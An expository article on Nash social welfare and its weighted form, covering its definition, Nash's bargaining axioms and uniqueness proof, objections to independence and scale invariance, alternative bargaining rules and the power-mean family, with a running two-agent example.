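# Nash social welfare and its weighted form: definition, axioms, and the trade-off between efficiency and fairness

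## Utilities, allocations and three ways to score an outcome

Nash social welfare is a way of ranking outcomes that affect several people. It assigns each person a number for how well they do and ranks outcomes by the product of these numbers. Economists use it in welfare economics and bargaining theory, and computer scientists use it to divide goods. Feng, Hu and Li (2026), in *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling*, also list water allocation and climate agreements among its applications. A weighted form covers cases where some people have a larger claim than others.

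Nash social welfare is named after the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) what two rational people should expect to gain from a deal if either can refuse it. He showed that a few conditions on the answer single out the deal with the highest product of the two gains. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the product to whole societies. They assumed a reference state, the "origin", that is one of the worst for everybody, and proved that only one social welfare function meets their criteria of rationality. Computer scientists adopted the idea because it is meant to produce divisions that are both fair and efficient, and because finding the best one is a hard problem. Cole and Gkatzelis, in *Approximating the Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items*, gave the first efficient algorithm that always comes within a constant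 factor of the best possible score. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, then proved strong fairness guarantees for indivisible goods. Their rule has run on Spliddit, a free fair-division website, since May 2016, and the Game Theory Society (2024) gave the paper its Kalai Prize for work between game theory and computer science.

### Agents, utilities and allocations

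The agents, numbered 1 to *n*, are people or groups such as households or districts. Each agent *i* has a utility $u_i$, a nonnegative number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent. Its meaning depends on the problem. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Moulin gives examples where utility is the distance from an agent's home to a waste dump, or the quantity of vitamins an agent gets from a share of some fruit. Anyone can check these quantities, and a unit means the same for every agent. Taste in cake or art has no common scale, so adding one person's enjoyment to another's is much harder to justify.

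The feasible outcomes are the ones available to choose from. Most often an outcome is an allocation, an assignment of goods to agents, but in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) the agents are voters and the outcome is an elected committee. Moulin uses the word welfarism for the view that only the list of utilities matters in comparing outcomes, whatever process or physical division of goods produced it. Every score defined below is welfarist, so two allocations get the same score if each agent's utility is the same in both, even if the goods are divided differently.

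What any rule can achieve depends heavily on whether the goods are divisible. Several agents can each receive a fraction of a divisible good, such as land or machine time, but an indivisible good, such as a painting, goes whole to one agent.

Most of the theory assumes additive utilities, meaning that an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the single goods in it. If $v_i(g)$ is agent *i*'s value for the whole of good *g*, and $x_{ig}$ is the fraction she receives, then

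$$u_i = \sum_g x_{ig}\, v_i(g),$$

and for indivisible goods every $x_{ig}$ is 0 or 1. The assumption leaves out a lot. A left shoe and a right shoe are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone, and a second refrigerator adds little to the first. Its great merit is that people can supply the numbers. Spliddit asks each user to spread 1,000 points over the goods. One user wrote to the site about four brothers with an inheritance of more than thirty pieces of furniture; thirty items already make over a billion possible bundles, and nobody is going to price them all.

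An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other feasible outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This condition rules out waste but does not measure fairness. As Moulin points out, giving everything to a single agent typically satisfies it. Many very different outcomes usually satisfy it, so choosing among them requires a further standard.

### Sum, minimum and product

Three such standards dominate the literature. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the utilities, egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off agent, and Nash welfare is the product:

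$$\sum_{i=1}^n u_i, \qquad \min_i u_i, \qquad \prod_{i=1}^n u_i.$$

Viswanathan (2026), in *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare*, gives the usual argument for the third score, the product. Maximising the sum is efficient but may be unfair to some agents, maximising the minimum is fair but may waste a lot, and the product "perfectly balances fairness and efficiency". "Perfectly" has no exact meaning there, and the definitions alone do not establish the claim.

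Authors write Nash welfare in three forms. Besides the plain product there is the geometric mean, which is the *n*-th root of the product, and there is the sum of logarithms:

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^n u_i\Big)^{1/n}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^n \ln u_i = \ln \prod_{i=1}^n u_i.$$

All three scores rank outcomes in the same order, because taking an *n*-th root or a logarithm of positive numbers never changes which is larger. So an outcome with a higher product also has a higher geometric mean and a higher sum of logarithms.

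The geometric mean is in the same units as the utilities and does not grow with the number of agents. If every agent has utility 5, it equals 5 for two agents or two hundred. The logarithmic form turns the product into a sum with one term per agent, which is far easier to optimise. The forms also measure closeness to the optimum differently. With two agents, an outcome whose product is 96 per cent of the best has a geometric mean of about 98 per cent of the best, so a claim that a method comes "close" to the optimum means little unless we know which form it uses. Results about algorithms normally use the geometric mean.

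### Ana and Ben

A small example shows the three standards coming apart. Ana and Ben are to share two goods, which they value as follows.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 |

Suppose first that both goods are divisible. Cutting each in half gives Ana and Ben a utility of 5 each, written (5, 5), but this is wasteful. Good 1 is worth one and a half times as much to Ana as to Ben, and good 2 only a quarter as much, so whenever Ana holds some of good 2 and Ben holds some of good 1, they can both gain by trading. At a Pareto optimal allocation, therefore, either Ben has all of good 2 or Ana has all of good 1.

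Take the case where Ben has all of good 2, and let Ana's fraction of good 1 be *x*. Her utility is $9x$. Ben's is $6(1-x)+4 = 10-6x$. The sum is then $10+3x$, which keeps rising until Ana has the whole of good 1, at utilities (9, 4). The minimum is highest where the two utilities meet, at $x = 2/3$, which gives (6, 6). The product is

$$9x(10-6x) = 90x - 54x^2,$$

and its slope, $90-108x$, reaches zero at $x = 5/6$. That gives (7.5, 5). In the remaining case, where Ana has all of good 1 and takes some of good 2 as well, Ben loses four units for every one she gains, and all three scores are lower than at (9, 4).

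| Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Ana's share of good 1 | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 4) | all | 13 | 4 | 36 |
| (7.5, 5) | five sixths | 12.5 | 5 | 37.5 |
| (6, 6) | two thirds | 12 | 6 | 36 |

The product peaks in the middle row, (7.5, 5), because moving away in either direction brings no net percentage gain. Moving from (6, 6) to (7.5, 5) gives Ana 25 per cent more and Ben about 17 per cent less, so the product rises. Moving on to (9, 4) would give Ana 20 per cent more and Ben 20 per cent less, and moving back to (6, 6) would do the reverse. With divisible goods, no switch away from the allocation that maximises the product brings percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Caragiannis and colleagues note that engineers who allocate capacity in communication networks call this property proportional fairness. The same outcome arises in a market where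 Ana and Ben start with equal budgets.

If the goods are indivisible, only four allocations give out both, with utilities (10, 0), (0, 10), (9, 4) and (1, 6). The sum, the minimum and the product are all highest at (9, 4), so Ben gets 4 under all three scores. They agree because there are no intermediate allocations where any of them could be higher.

### Zeros

At (10, 0) Ana has everything and the product is zero, the same as if both goods were thrown away. One agent with zero utility makes the product zero, however many other agents there are and however well off they are. If ninety-nine agents have a utility of 1,000 each and one has zero, the outcome scores below one in which a hundred agents have 0.01 each, because the second product is tiny but positive. The utilities sum to 99,000 in the first outcome and 1 in the second. In the logarithmic form, the agent with zero utility contributes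 minus infinity.

The same arithmetic has a less dramatic effect when a utility is just above zero. Ng (1981) objected in *Bentham or Nash?* that a minute and perhaps barely perceptible change for someone at a very low level of welfare could outweigh enormous changes for everyone else. If two agents have utilities of 0.001 and 1,000, the product doubles when the first gains 0.001 or when the second gains 1,000. The objection seems strongest when utility measures the welfare of a whole life. Heavy weight on an agent's first item is easier to accept when zero only means that the agent gets none of the furniture being divided.

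When three agents divide two paintings, at least one agent gets nothing, so every allocation scores zero and the product can't distinguish sensible allocations from bad ones. The maximum Nash welfare (MNW) rule of Caragiannis and colleagues first finds a largest set of agents who can all have positive utility at once. It then maximises the product of utilities within that set and gives nothing to the agents outside it. When all agents can have positive utility at once, the rule maximises the product of everyone's utilities.

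The choice of zero therefore matters. Nash set it at the outcome in which the bargainers fail to cooperate, now usually called the disagreement point. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack barter possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him, for Jack's pen, toy and knife, worth 20 to him, so he gains 12. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him for things worth 9, so he gains 5. Nash multiplies the two gains, 12 and 5. He leaves out the value of what each boy owned at the start, because each could have kept it without a deal.

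The outcome that maximises the product of utilities can depend on where each agent's zero is set. Suppose Ben already owns something worth 2 to him, and we count it by adding 2 to his utility in every outcome. The product becomes $9x(12-6x)$, which is highest at $x = 1$, so Ben loses the sixth of good 1 that he had before. The sum-maximising choice does not change, because every outcome's sum rises by the same amount. Moulin shows the same difficulty in choosing a site for a public facility. An agent's utility falls with her distance from the facility and has no natural minimum to use as zero, and two reasonable ways of setting the zero can lead to quite different sites. In a plain division of goods, the natural zero is receiving nothing, and most work on fair division uses it without comment.

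### Weights

Agents do not always have equal claims. Organisations or districts that share out food packs or medical supplies may have different entitlements, to take a case from *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (2021). Weighted Nash social welfare expresses this by raising each agent's utility to the power of her weight, the share of consideration she is due:

$$\prod_{i=1}^n u_i^{\,w_i}, \qquad w_i > 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^n w_i = 1.$$

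With equal weights $w_i = 1/n$, weighted Nash welfare is the ordinary geometric mean of the utilities. Feng and colleagues call this case the unweighted problem. The logarithm of weighted Nash welfare is $\sum_i w_i \ln u_i$. Because every weight is positive, one agent with zero utility makes the whole score zero, however small that agent's entitlement.

The weights in the formula above apply to agents, but "weighted" can have a different meaning in work on elections. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* uses a candidate-weighted Nash welfare, which applies weights to the candidates within each voter's utility and counts all voters equally.

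## The axioms that lead to a product

Nash derived the product from conditions that economists call axioms. The argument for the product depends on how good these axioms are, and critics have criticized one of them since the 1950s.

### The bargaining problem

A bargaining problem consists of a disagreement point and a feasible set, which contains every list of utilities that the agents could reach by agreement. Any one agent can cause disagreement by refusing, but every other outcome needs everyone's consent. A bargaining rule picks one feasible list for each problem.

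Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a rule can serve as a prediction of what rational people would agree on or as advice to an arbitrator on what to decide. Nash meant his rule as a prediction, but anyone who uses the product to judge the welfare of a society needs it to work as advice. An axiom may be convincing for one purpose and doubtful for the other.

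Nash took his notion of utility from the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published a few years earlier. Suppose a child is indifferent between a toy for certain and a 50 per cent chance of a bicycle, with nothing otherwise. If getting nothing counts as zero, the toy has half the utility of the bicycle. Choices like this determine a person's utilities except for the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. Setting the zero at the disagreement point leaves only each person's unit arbitrary.

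Lotteries also make the feasible set convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This is because a lottery between two feasible outcomes is itself feasible. Suppose that Ana and Ben's two goods are indivisible, that Ben takes good 2, and that a lottery decides who gets good 1. Whatever the odds, their expected utilities lie on the same line as if they had divided good 1 into shares.

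In their modern form the four axioms are these:

- Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a Pareto optimal outcome.
- Symmetry: if swapping the agents around leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, all agents get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive constant changes the units of the answer and leaves the chosen outcome alone.
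- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks an outcome, and some of the other outcomes then drop out, the rule still picks it.

Nash did not list scale invariance among his assumptions, because he treated it as part of what utility means. Kıbrıs shows its effect with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The Union's gain is $1-t$ and the candidate's is $t$, so the product of the gains is highest at a tariff of one half. Doubling the Union's utilities expresses the same preferences in another unit, and the product is still highest at one half. A rule that equalises the two gains would move the tariff from one half to two thirds, which benefits the candidate although neither side's preferences have changed.

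For Nash, symmetry expressed equal bargaining skill. He admitted that independence was harder to explain. He argued that if two people would settle on some bargain when they have many options, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue certain other options. The promise leaves them with fewer options, but they should still reach the same bargain.

### The proof

The product rule satisfies the axioms. Rescaling one agent's utility multiplies every product by the same constant, so the same outcome still has the highest product. Raising one utility while lowering none raises the product. Removing other outcomes does not change which one is best. In a convex set there is only one best outcome, because the midpoint between two different outcomes with equal products has a higher product than either. In a symmetric problem, that outcome must give everyone the same utility, because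 otherwise swapping two agents' unequal utilities would produce another best outcome.

The harder half of the proof is showing that no other rule satisfies the axioms. Nash proved this for two agents, and the same steps work for any *n*. Take a feasible set in which all utilities are at least zero, and let $u^*$ be the point with the highest product.

First, we divide each agent's utilities by what that agent gets at $u^*$. The point with the highest product is now (1, ..., 1), and by scale invariance the rule's choice is rescaled in the same way.

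Second, every feasible point *v* now has utilities that sum to at most *n*. Suppose one had a larger sum. By convexity we could move a small fraction *t* of the way from (1, ..., 1) towards it, and the product at the new point would be

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \big(1+t(v_i-1)\big) = 1 + t\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n v_i - n\Big) + \text{terms in } t^2 \text{ and higher}.$$

For small *t* the middle term outweighs the rest, so the product would exceed 1. That is impossible, because 1 is the highest product.

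The third step uses the larger set of all nonnegative lists with a sum of at most *n*. Swapping agents leaves this set unchanged, so symmetry requires the rule to give them equal utilities, and Pareto optimality requires those utilities to sum to *n*. The rule must therefore pick (1, ..., 1) from the larger set.

Fourth, the rescaled feasible set lies inside the larger one and contains (1, ..., 1), so by independence the rule picks that point from the rescaled set too. Undoing the rescaling turns the point back into $u^*$, which completes the proof. Only the third step uses symmetry, and without it the remaining axioms also allow products with unequal weights.

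Ana and Ben's divisible goods illustrate the construction. The product is highest at (7.5, 5), so we divide Ana's utilities by 7.5 and Ben's by 5. When Ana has the fraction *x* of good 1 and Ben has the rest, their utilities of $9x$ and $10-6x$ become $1.2x$ and $2-1.2x$, which sum to 2. If Ana takes some of good 2 as well, the sum falls below 2. The larger set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its corner (2, 0) corresponds to a utility of 15 for Ana in the original units, although both goods together are worth only 10 to her. The proof therefore solves Ana and Ben's problem by using a larger one that includes utilities Ana cannot reach.

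This argument requires convexity. If the goods are indivisible and lotteries are ruled out, the product is largest at (9, 4). Rescaling by 9 and 4 turns the feasible outcome (0, 10) into (0, 2.5), which lies above the line, so the second step fails. Kaneko (1980), in *An extension of the Nash bargaining problem*, extended Nash's model to non-convex sets and showed that the result is formally equivalent to the Nash social welfare function.

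### From choosing an outcome to ranking them all

A bargaining rule selects one outcome, while a social welfare function ranks any two states of a society. Nakamura and Kaneko obtained such a ranking by reinterpreting the disagreement point as an origin, a state that is worst for everyone and need not be anyone's threat. Their conditions on the ranking are a Pareto condition, anonymity (individuals' names do not matter), continuity, and a version of independence under which the social ranking of two states depends only on how individuals rank lotteries involving those two states and the origin.

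This last condition is the main reason the ranking takes the form of a product. Suppose there are two agents and two outcomes, A with utilities (2, 8) and B with utilities (5, 3), and the origin gives both agents zero utility. Agent 1 is indifferent between A for certain and a 40 per cent chance of B with the origin otherwise, because 2 is 40 per cent of 5. Agent 2 is indifferent between B for certain and a 37.5 per cent chance of A with the origin otherwise. The ranking may use only these two percentages, so the units in which we wrote the utilities do not affect it. The product is higher for A, 16 to 15, exactly because 40 per cent is more than 37.5 per cent.

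No other ranking fits the axioms. The outcome (5, 3.2) has the same product as A. Dividing agent 1's utilities by 2 and agent 2's by 3.2 turns A into (1, 2.5) and the other outcome into (2.5, 1). These are mirror images, so a ranking that ignores names must rank them equally. A is therefore as good as (5, 3.2), which is better than B because it gives agent 2 more and agent 1 the same. The same argument shows that any two outcomes with equal products are equally good. With more than two agents, it changes two utilities at a time.

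Percentages of this kind make sense even for people whose choices under risk violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. *The ordinal Nash social welfare function* builds a ranking directly from these percentages, again with a common worst state as origin and a weakened independence axiom. The ranking is complete and free of cycles only under further conditions.

### Which changes in the numbers matter

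Moulin reaches the same result by asking more generally which changes in the way we measure utility should leave the social ranking the same. He considers rankings that treat agents alike, rise with each agent's utility, and can be represented by a numerical formula. Of these, only the Nash ranking is unaffected when we change the units of each agent's utility separately, and only the utilitarian ranking is unaffected when we shift each agent's zero separately. If we require only that the ranking stay the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same number, a family of rankings that includes both remains.

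The egalitarian leximin ordering also has a characterisation. Leximin compares the worst-off agents first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. Applying any increasing function to utilities, the same one for everyone, leaves the ordering unchanged, a property Moulin calls independence of the common utility pace. Other orderings share this property, but only leximin also satisfies the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, under which a transfer of utility that narrows the gap between two agents and keeps their total the same never makes matters worse.

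Outcomes A and B show all three kinds of change.

| Change in the numbers | A | B | Product favours | Sum favours | Worst-off agent favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 8) | (5, 3) | A, 16 to 15 | A, 10 to 8 | B, 3 to 2 |
| Agent 1's utilities times 10 | (20, 8) | (50, 3) | A, 160 to 150 | B, 53 to 28 | A, 8 to 3 |
| Agent 2's utilities plus 10 | (2, 18) | (5, 13) | B, 65 to 36 | A, 20 to 18 | B, 5 to 2 |
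| Every utility *u* becomes 10 − 10/*u* | (5, 8.75) | (8, 6.67) | B, 53.3 to 43.8 | B, 14.7 to 13.8 | B, 6.67 to 5 |

The ranking by product is unchanged in the second row, and the ranking by sum is unchanged in the third. The fourth change reverses both rankings and preserves only the comparison of the worst-off agents. That comparison also holds in the third row, but only because the 10 was added to agent 2's utilities. Adding it to agent 1's would have reversed the comparison.

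The choice among the three standards depends partly on what we know. If we can't compare the units or levels of different people's utilities, and our only zero comes from a common reference outcome, the product is the standard that uses just the information we have. If we can compare people's gains and losses but don't know anyone's zero, that standard is the sum. There is a good case for using the product in fair division because people's reported values have no common unit, while getting nothing is an obvious zero.

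### Objections to independence

Independence has drawn more criticism than the other three axioms. Luce and Raiffa argued in 1957 that removing options may change a bargaining situation drastically even if the agreed outcome is still available. William Thomson asked, about a loss of options that falls mainly on one agent, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" Nakada and Nakamura (2025) quote him in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* and trace much of the later literature to this worry.

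The proof above contains an example. In the imaginary triangle, Ana could get at most 15 and Ben at most 10, and (7.5, 5) gives each of them half of their maximum. In the real problem, Ana can get at most 10. She has lost options and Ben has lost none that he would care about, yet maximizing the product still gives her 7.5.

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposed a rule that responds to such losses. It gives all agents the same fraction of the most they could each get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the triangle it picks (7.5, 5), as Nash's rule does. In the real problem each agent could get at most 10, so it picks (6, 6). This is also the egalitarian choice, because the two maximums are equal. Unlike the egalitarian rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would choose the same outcome if we multiplied Ana's utilities by ten.

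Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms keep Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replace independence with monotonicity, which says that an agent should not lose if the feasible set grows while the highest utility each other agent can get stays the same. Nash's rule violates this. If the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), the product is highest at (75, 75). Replacing the corner (75, 75) with (100, 70) enlarges the set. At every positive utility for agent 1, agent 2 can now get more than before, and neither agent's maximum has changed. But the highest product moves to (100, 70), so agent 2 loses 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both agents about 77 in the enlarged set.

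The uniqueness proof for two agents is similar to Nash's. After rescaling so that each agent's highest feasible utility is 1, the rule picks some point (*k*, *k*). The feasible set contains a smaller symmetric set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (*k*, *k*), from which any rule satisfying the axioms must pick (*k*, *k*) by symmetry and Pareto optimality. Under the axioms, enlarging this set to the full feasible set may not hurt either agent. No feasible point is better for one agent without being worse for the other, so the choice must remain (*k*, *k*). For more than two agents, *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) finds a unique extension, using axioms that include a restricted form of independence that applies when each agent's highest feasible utility stays the same.

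The objection to independence is stronger when the rule is meant to predict how people bargain, because a bargainer who loses options may lose leverage. An arbitrator who wants to rank outcomes has much more reason to keep independence. Nakada and Nakamura prove that an efficient and continuous rule satisfies a strong form of independence exactly when it picks the highest available outcome in a single consistent ranking. Without independence, the comparison of two outcomes can therefore depend on what else was available.

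Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, introduces his rule with an example in which two people want the same indivisible item. The product of their expected utilities is zero if either of them gets the item outright and one quarter if an arbitrator tosses a coin, so Nash's rule ranks the coin toss strictly above both outcomes. An arbitrator who follows the theory of choice under risk cannot rank them that way, because such an arbitrator values the coin toss at the average of the values of its two results, and an average never exceeds both.

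Peitler therefore requires that an outcome which is best without lotteries remains among the best when lotteries become available, and that any mixture of two equally good outcomes is equally good. He adds Pareto optimality, scale invariance, a weak form of symmetry, and independence restricted to cases where each agent's best attainable utility stays the same. Together these single out the relative utilitarian rule, which divides each agent's utility by the best that agent could attain and maximises the sum:

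$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{u_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \text{the highest feasible utility of agent } i.$$

In Ana and Ben's problem, where the goods are divisible and each person can get at most 10, the rule picks (9, 4). The three scale-invariant rules therefore choose different outcomes: (6, 6), (7.5, 5) and (9, 4).

Unlike the product, the relative utilitarian rule has the weakness that adding an outcome can change its choice even when the new outcome is not chosen. If only A, B and disagreement are available, A scores 2/5 + 8/8 = 1.4 and B scores 5/5 + 3/8 = 1.375, so the rule chooses A. If an outcome C that gives agent 1 nothing and agent 2 a utility of 40 is added, agent 2's best utility becomes 40, and the scores become 0.6 for A, 1.075 for B and 1 for C. The rule switches to B, and agent 2's utility falls from 8 to 3.

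Many people will also feel that the coin toss is right. Peitler answers that it appeals to them for reasons the model leaves out: losers may mind less after a public toss, a toss is a sensible way to break a tie, and it protects against a biased arbitrator. He notes that the American Arbitration Association reports a clear decision for one side in more than 94.5 per cent of its cases. That is evidence about how arbitrators behave, but it hardly settles whether an equal chance is itself a form of fairness. People who think it is will see no defect in the product here.

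Nakada and Nakamura keep the part of independence that Thomson attacked and question another part. When a rule may choose several outcomes, full independence implies that if two outcomes are chosen from a set and one of them is still chosen after the set is enlarged, the other must be too. They describe a society that cannot decide between an equal outcome with low utilities and an unequal one with a high total. Then a third option appears that is better for everyone than the equal outcome, but still not clearly better than the unequal one. The sensible response is to keep the unequal outcome and the third option and drop the equal outcome, but full independence forbids this.

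With that part weakened, and with efficiency, scale invariance and continuity in place, they obtain a class of rules they call coarse Nash solutions. Each rule specifies which lists of percentage changes, measured in logarithms, count as improvements. A change that benefits everybody must count, a change that benefits nobody must not count, and two improvements in a row must together make an improvement. The rule then selects every feasible outcome that no other feasible outcome improves on.

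One such rule counts a change as an improvement only if everybody gains or the product rises by more than 10 per cent. It would select both A and B, since 16 exceeds 15 by less than 7 per cent. Another applies several sets of weights and counts only changes that raise every weighted product. If agent 1's weight might be 0.4 or 0.6, A wins with the first and B with the second, so this rule also selects both. If the rule must also be anonymous, the outcomes with the highest ordinary product are always among those selected. Nakada and Nakamura thus make the product less decisive without overturning it, but they do not address the objection of Ana's hypothetical opponent, who thinks that lost options should count.

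*Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice* (Bossert and Peters, 1998) also derives the product, but relies less on axioms about the choice itself. It considers bargains with several attributes, such as a wage and a level of employment, and puts much of the structure into the individuals' preferences, including a worst value of an attribute that spoils the whole bargain. Together with efficiency and a condition that treats the choices of the separate attributes independently, this yields products with possibly unequal weights. The result is only as general as its assumption about preferences, and many bargains have no attribute that can spoil the whole bargain.

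### Where to put the zero

The third row of the table summarizes the practical difficulty that Moulin's public facility raises. If the town lies along a single road, an agent's utility can be set to zero when the agent's distance from the facility equals the length of the town, or when the facility is at the spot in town farthest from the agent's home.

Neither zero is obviously wrong, but they can put the facility in different places. Suppose a town one kilometre long has one resident at an end and another at its midpoint, and the facility stands *y* kilometres from that end, somewhere between them. With the first zero, their utilities are $1-y$ and $\tfrac12+y$, and the product is highest at a quarter of a kilometre, halfway between their homes. With the second zero, the utilities are $1-y$ and $y$, and the product is highest at half a kilometre, at the second resident's home.

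Agents can exploit this. Moulin notes that under the Nash rule an agent always benefits from raising their own zero. For example, if Ben claims an outside offer worth 2 to him, the product becomes $9x(8-6x)$, which is highest at $x = 2/3$, and Ben's utility rises from 5 to 6.

Nakamura and Kaneko's worst state gives everybody the same origin, so individuals cannot claim their own, but it leaves open how bad that origin should be. For Ana and Ben, the outcomes (6, 6) and (9, 4) both have a product of 36. If a worse origin adds 100 to every utility, (9, 4) has the larger product, 11,336 against 11,236. As the origin falls by equal amounts for everyone, the product ranks outcomes more like the sum does, because a gain of 1 becomes nearly the same percentage gain for each person. Calling the product a compromise between efficiency and fairness therefore means little until someone has fixed the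 origin.

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, tries to do without a given zero. His example is two flatmates in the only available apartment in town who must agree on rules for cleaning, music and guests. If they fail to agree they still live together, somehow, and nobody can say in advance how. He asks for a solution *s* and a reference point *r* at the same time, and shows that natural extensions of Nash's four axioms lead to the pair that maximises

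$$(s_1 - r_1)(s_2 - r_2)$$

over all feasible *s* and *r* with *s* at least as good for both. The proof encloses the feasible set in a symmetric rectangle that touches it at both points, so that Nash's argument works at the top and the bottom simultaneously. This is an elegant answer for two agents, but the reference point lies on the edge of the feasible set, and a terrible new option that nobody would choose can shift it and the solution with it.

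### Ignoring how much people care

Scale invariance is open to a moral objection. Suppose the second row of the table shows hours of pain relief, and agent 1 really does get ten times as many hours as before. Outcome A gives agent 1 20 hours and agent 2 8 hours, while outcome B gives them 50 and 3. The product still favours A, although agent 1 gets thirty fewer hours than under B and agent 2 gets five more. If the hours are comparable, a rule that treats the factor of ten as a change of unit ignores a morally relevant fact.

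The natural reply is that nobody has to impose scale invariance where a common unit exists. Where utility has an absolute meaning, such as what people would pay, Peitler drops scale invariance, restores full independence and arrives at the plain sum. Ng thinks that welfare in general has a common unit, and he defends the unweighted sum partly with the economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal to count one just-noticeable improvement as equal for everybody. People who accept that proposal have little use for the product as a measure of welfare, although they could still use it to divide goods such as furniture.

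When utility measures taste, the lost information about intensity is unreliable anyway. Moulin imagines people in a shared room who each like one of five radio stations. Under the sum, a handful of very enthusiastic listeners could get their station played all day, so everybody has a reason to exaggerate. Under the egalitarian rule, people gain by claiming to enjoy their station less than they do. The Nash rule removes both incentives because it gives each station a share of the time proportional to its number of fans, however much they enjoy it.

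It does not remove every incentive, because utilities in Nash's sense also reflect attitudes to risk. In the tariff negotiation, suppose the candidate country is averse to risk, so that its utility is $\sqrt{t}$ instead of $t$. The Nash tariff then falls from one half to one third, to the candidate's disadvantage. The Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff also falls, to 0.38. Both sides therefore do best to pretend to be as indifferent to risk as they plausibly can. Kıbrıs reports that when two agents divide a single good under the Nash rule, this pretence leads to an equal split. A penalty for caution is reasonable in a prediction about bargaining, but it is difficult to defend as a principle of justice, since being cautious does not obviously weaken a person's claim.

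## Between the sum and the minimum

When people's utilities share a common unit, there is no longer a reason to require scale invariance, and the product is no longer the only candidate. Moulin shows that the rankings that satisfy the remaining, weaker conditions form one family, with the sum at one end, the minimum at the other and the product in between. Feldman, Mauras and Ponitka (2024) note in *On Optimal Tradeoffs between EFX and Nash Welfare* that the literature often describes Nash welfare as interpolating between the sum and the minimum.

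### The power means

Moulin starts from rankings that are continuous, treat agents alike and rise with each agent's utility. He then adds three conditions.

Under independence of unconcerned agents, an agent whose utility is the same in two outcomes has no influence on how they are ranked. A town choosing between two bus routes can therefore ignore the utilities of people who never take the bus. With three or more agents, this condition lets us write the ranking as a sum, $\sum_i g(u_i)$, with the same increasing function *g* for every agent.

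Independence of common scale says that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number leaves the ranking alone, so counting in cents or in dollars makes no difference. Under the sum of *g*'s, a small extra unit for an agent with utility *u* adds about $g'(u)$. The ranking therefore trades a unit for an agent at 2 against a unit for an agent at 6 at the rate $g'(2)/g'(6)$. After everything doubles, the rate is $g'(4)/g'(12)$, and the condition requires the two rates to be equal. Only power functions keep all such rates fixed, so apart from a constant factor

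$$g'(u) = u^{p-1}$$

for some number *p*.

The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle requires $p \le 1$. If narrowing a gap while keeping the total fixed never makes matters worse, an extra unit of utility must count at least as much at a low utility as at a high one. With $p = 2$, the ranking would use the sum of squares and place (10, 0) above (5, 5), by 100 to 50.

Integrating $g'$ gives $u^p/p$, or $\ln u$ when $p = 0$. The resulting rankings are those of the power means

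$$M_p(u) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,\ p \ne 0.$$

At $p = 1$, $M_p$ is the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. When $p$ is close to zero, $u^p$ is close to $1 + p\ln u$, and $M_p$ approaches the geometric mean. When $p$ is very negative, the smallest utility, $m$, dominates the sum, and $M_p$ lies between $m$ and $m\,n^{1/|p|}$, which approaches $m$ as $p \to -\infty$. In this limit the ranking becomes leximin.

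The parameter *p* sets how much more a unit of utility counts for someone who has less. If one agent has half of another's utility, a unit for her counts $2^{1-p}$ times as much. In the example of Ana and Ben, good 1 is worth one and a half times as much to Ana as to Ben. When the goods are divisible, Ana's utility in the best outcome is therefore $1.5^{1/(1-p)}$ times Ben's, unless she already has all of good 1.

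| *p* | Weight of a unit for someone half as well off | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (9, 4) | 13 |
| 1/2 | 1.4 | (9, 4) | 13 |
| 0 | 2 | (7.5, 5) | 12.5 |
| −1 | 4 | (6.74, 5.51) | 12.25 |
| −9 | 1,024 | (6.15, 5.90) | 12.05 |
| towards −∞ | without limit | (6, 6) | 12 |

Every *p* from one half to 1 leads to (9, 4). A ranking can be noticeably more egalitarian than the sum and still lead to the same outcome, because Ana already has all of good 1 and giving her the rest would reduce Ben's utility too much.

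### Gains and losses in percentages

At $p = 0$ an extra unit counts $1/u$, so a gain matters in proportion to what the agent already has. Nash's uniqueness proof contains the exact version of this. After dividing each agent's utility by its value at the Nash optimum $u^*$, every point *v* of a convex feasible set had utilities that summed to at most *n*. Subtracting 1 for each agent turns this into

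$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{v_i - u_i^*}{u_i^*} \le 0.$$

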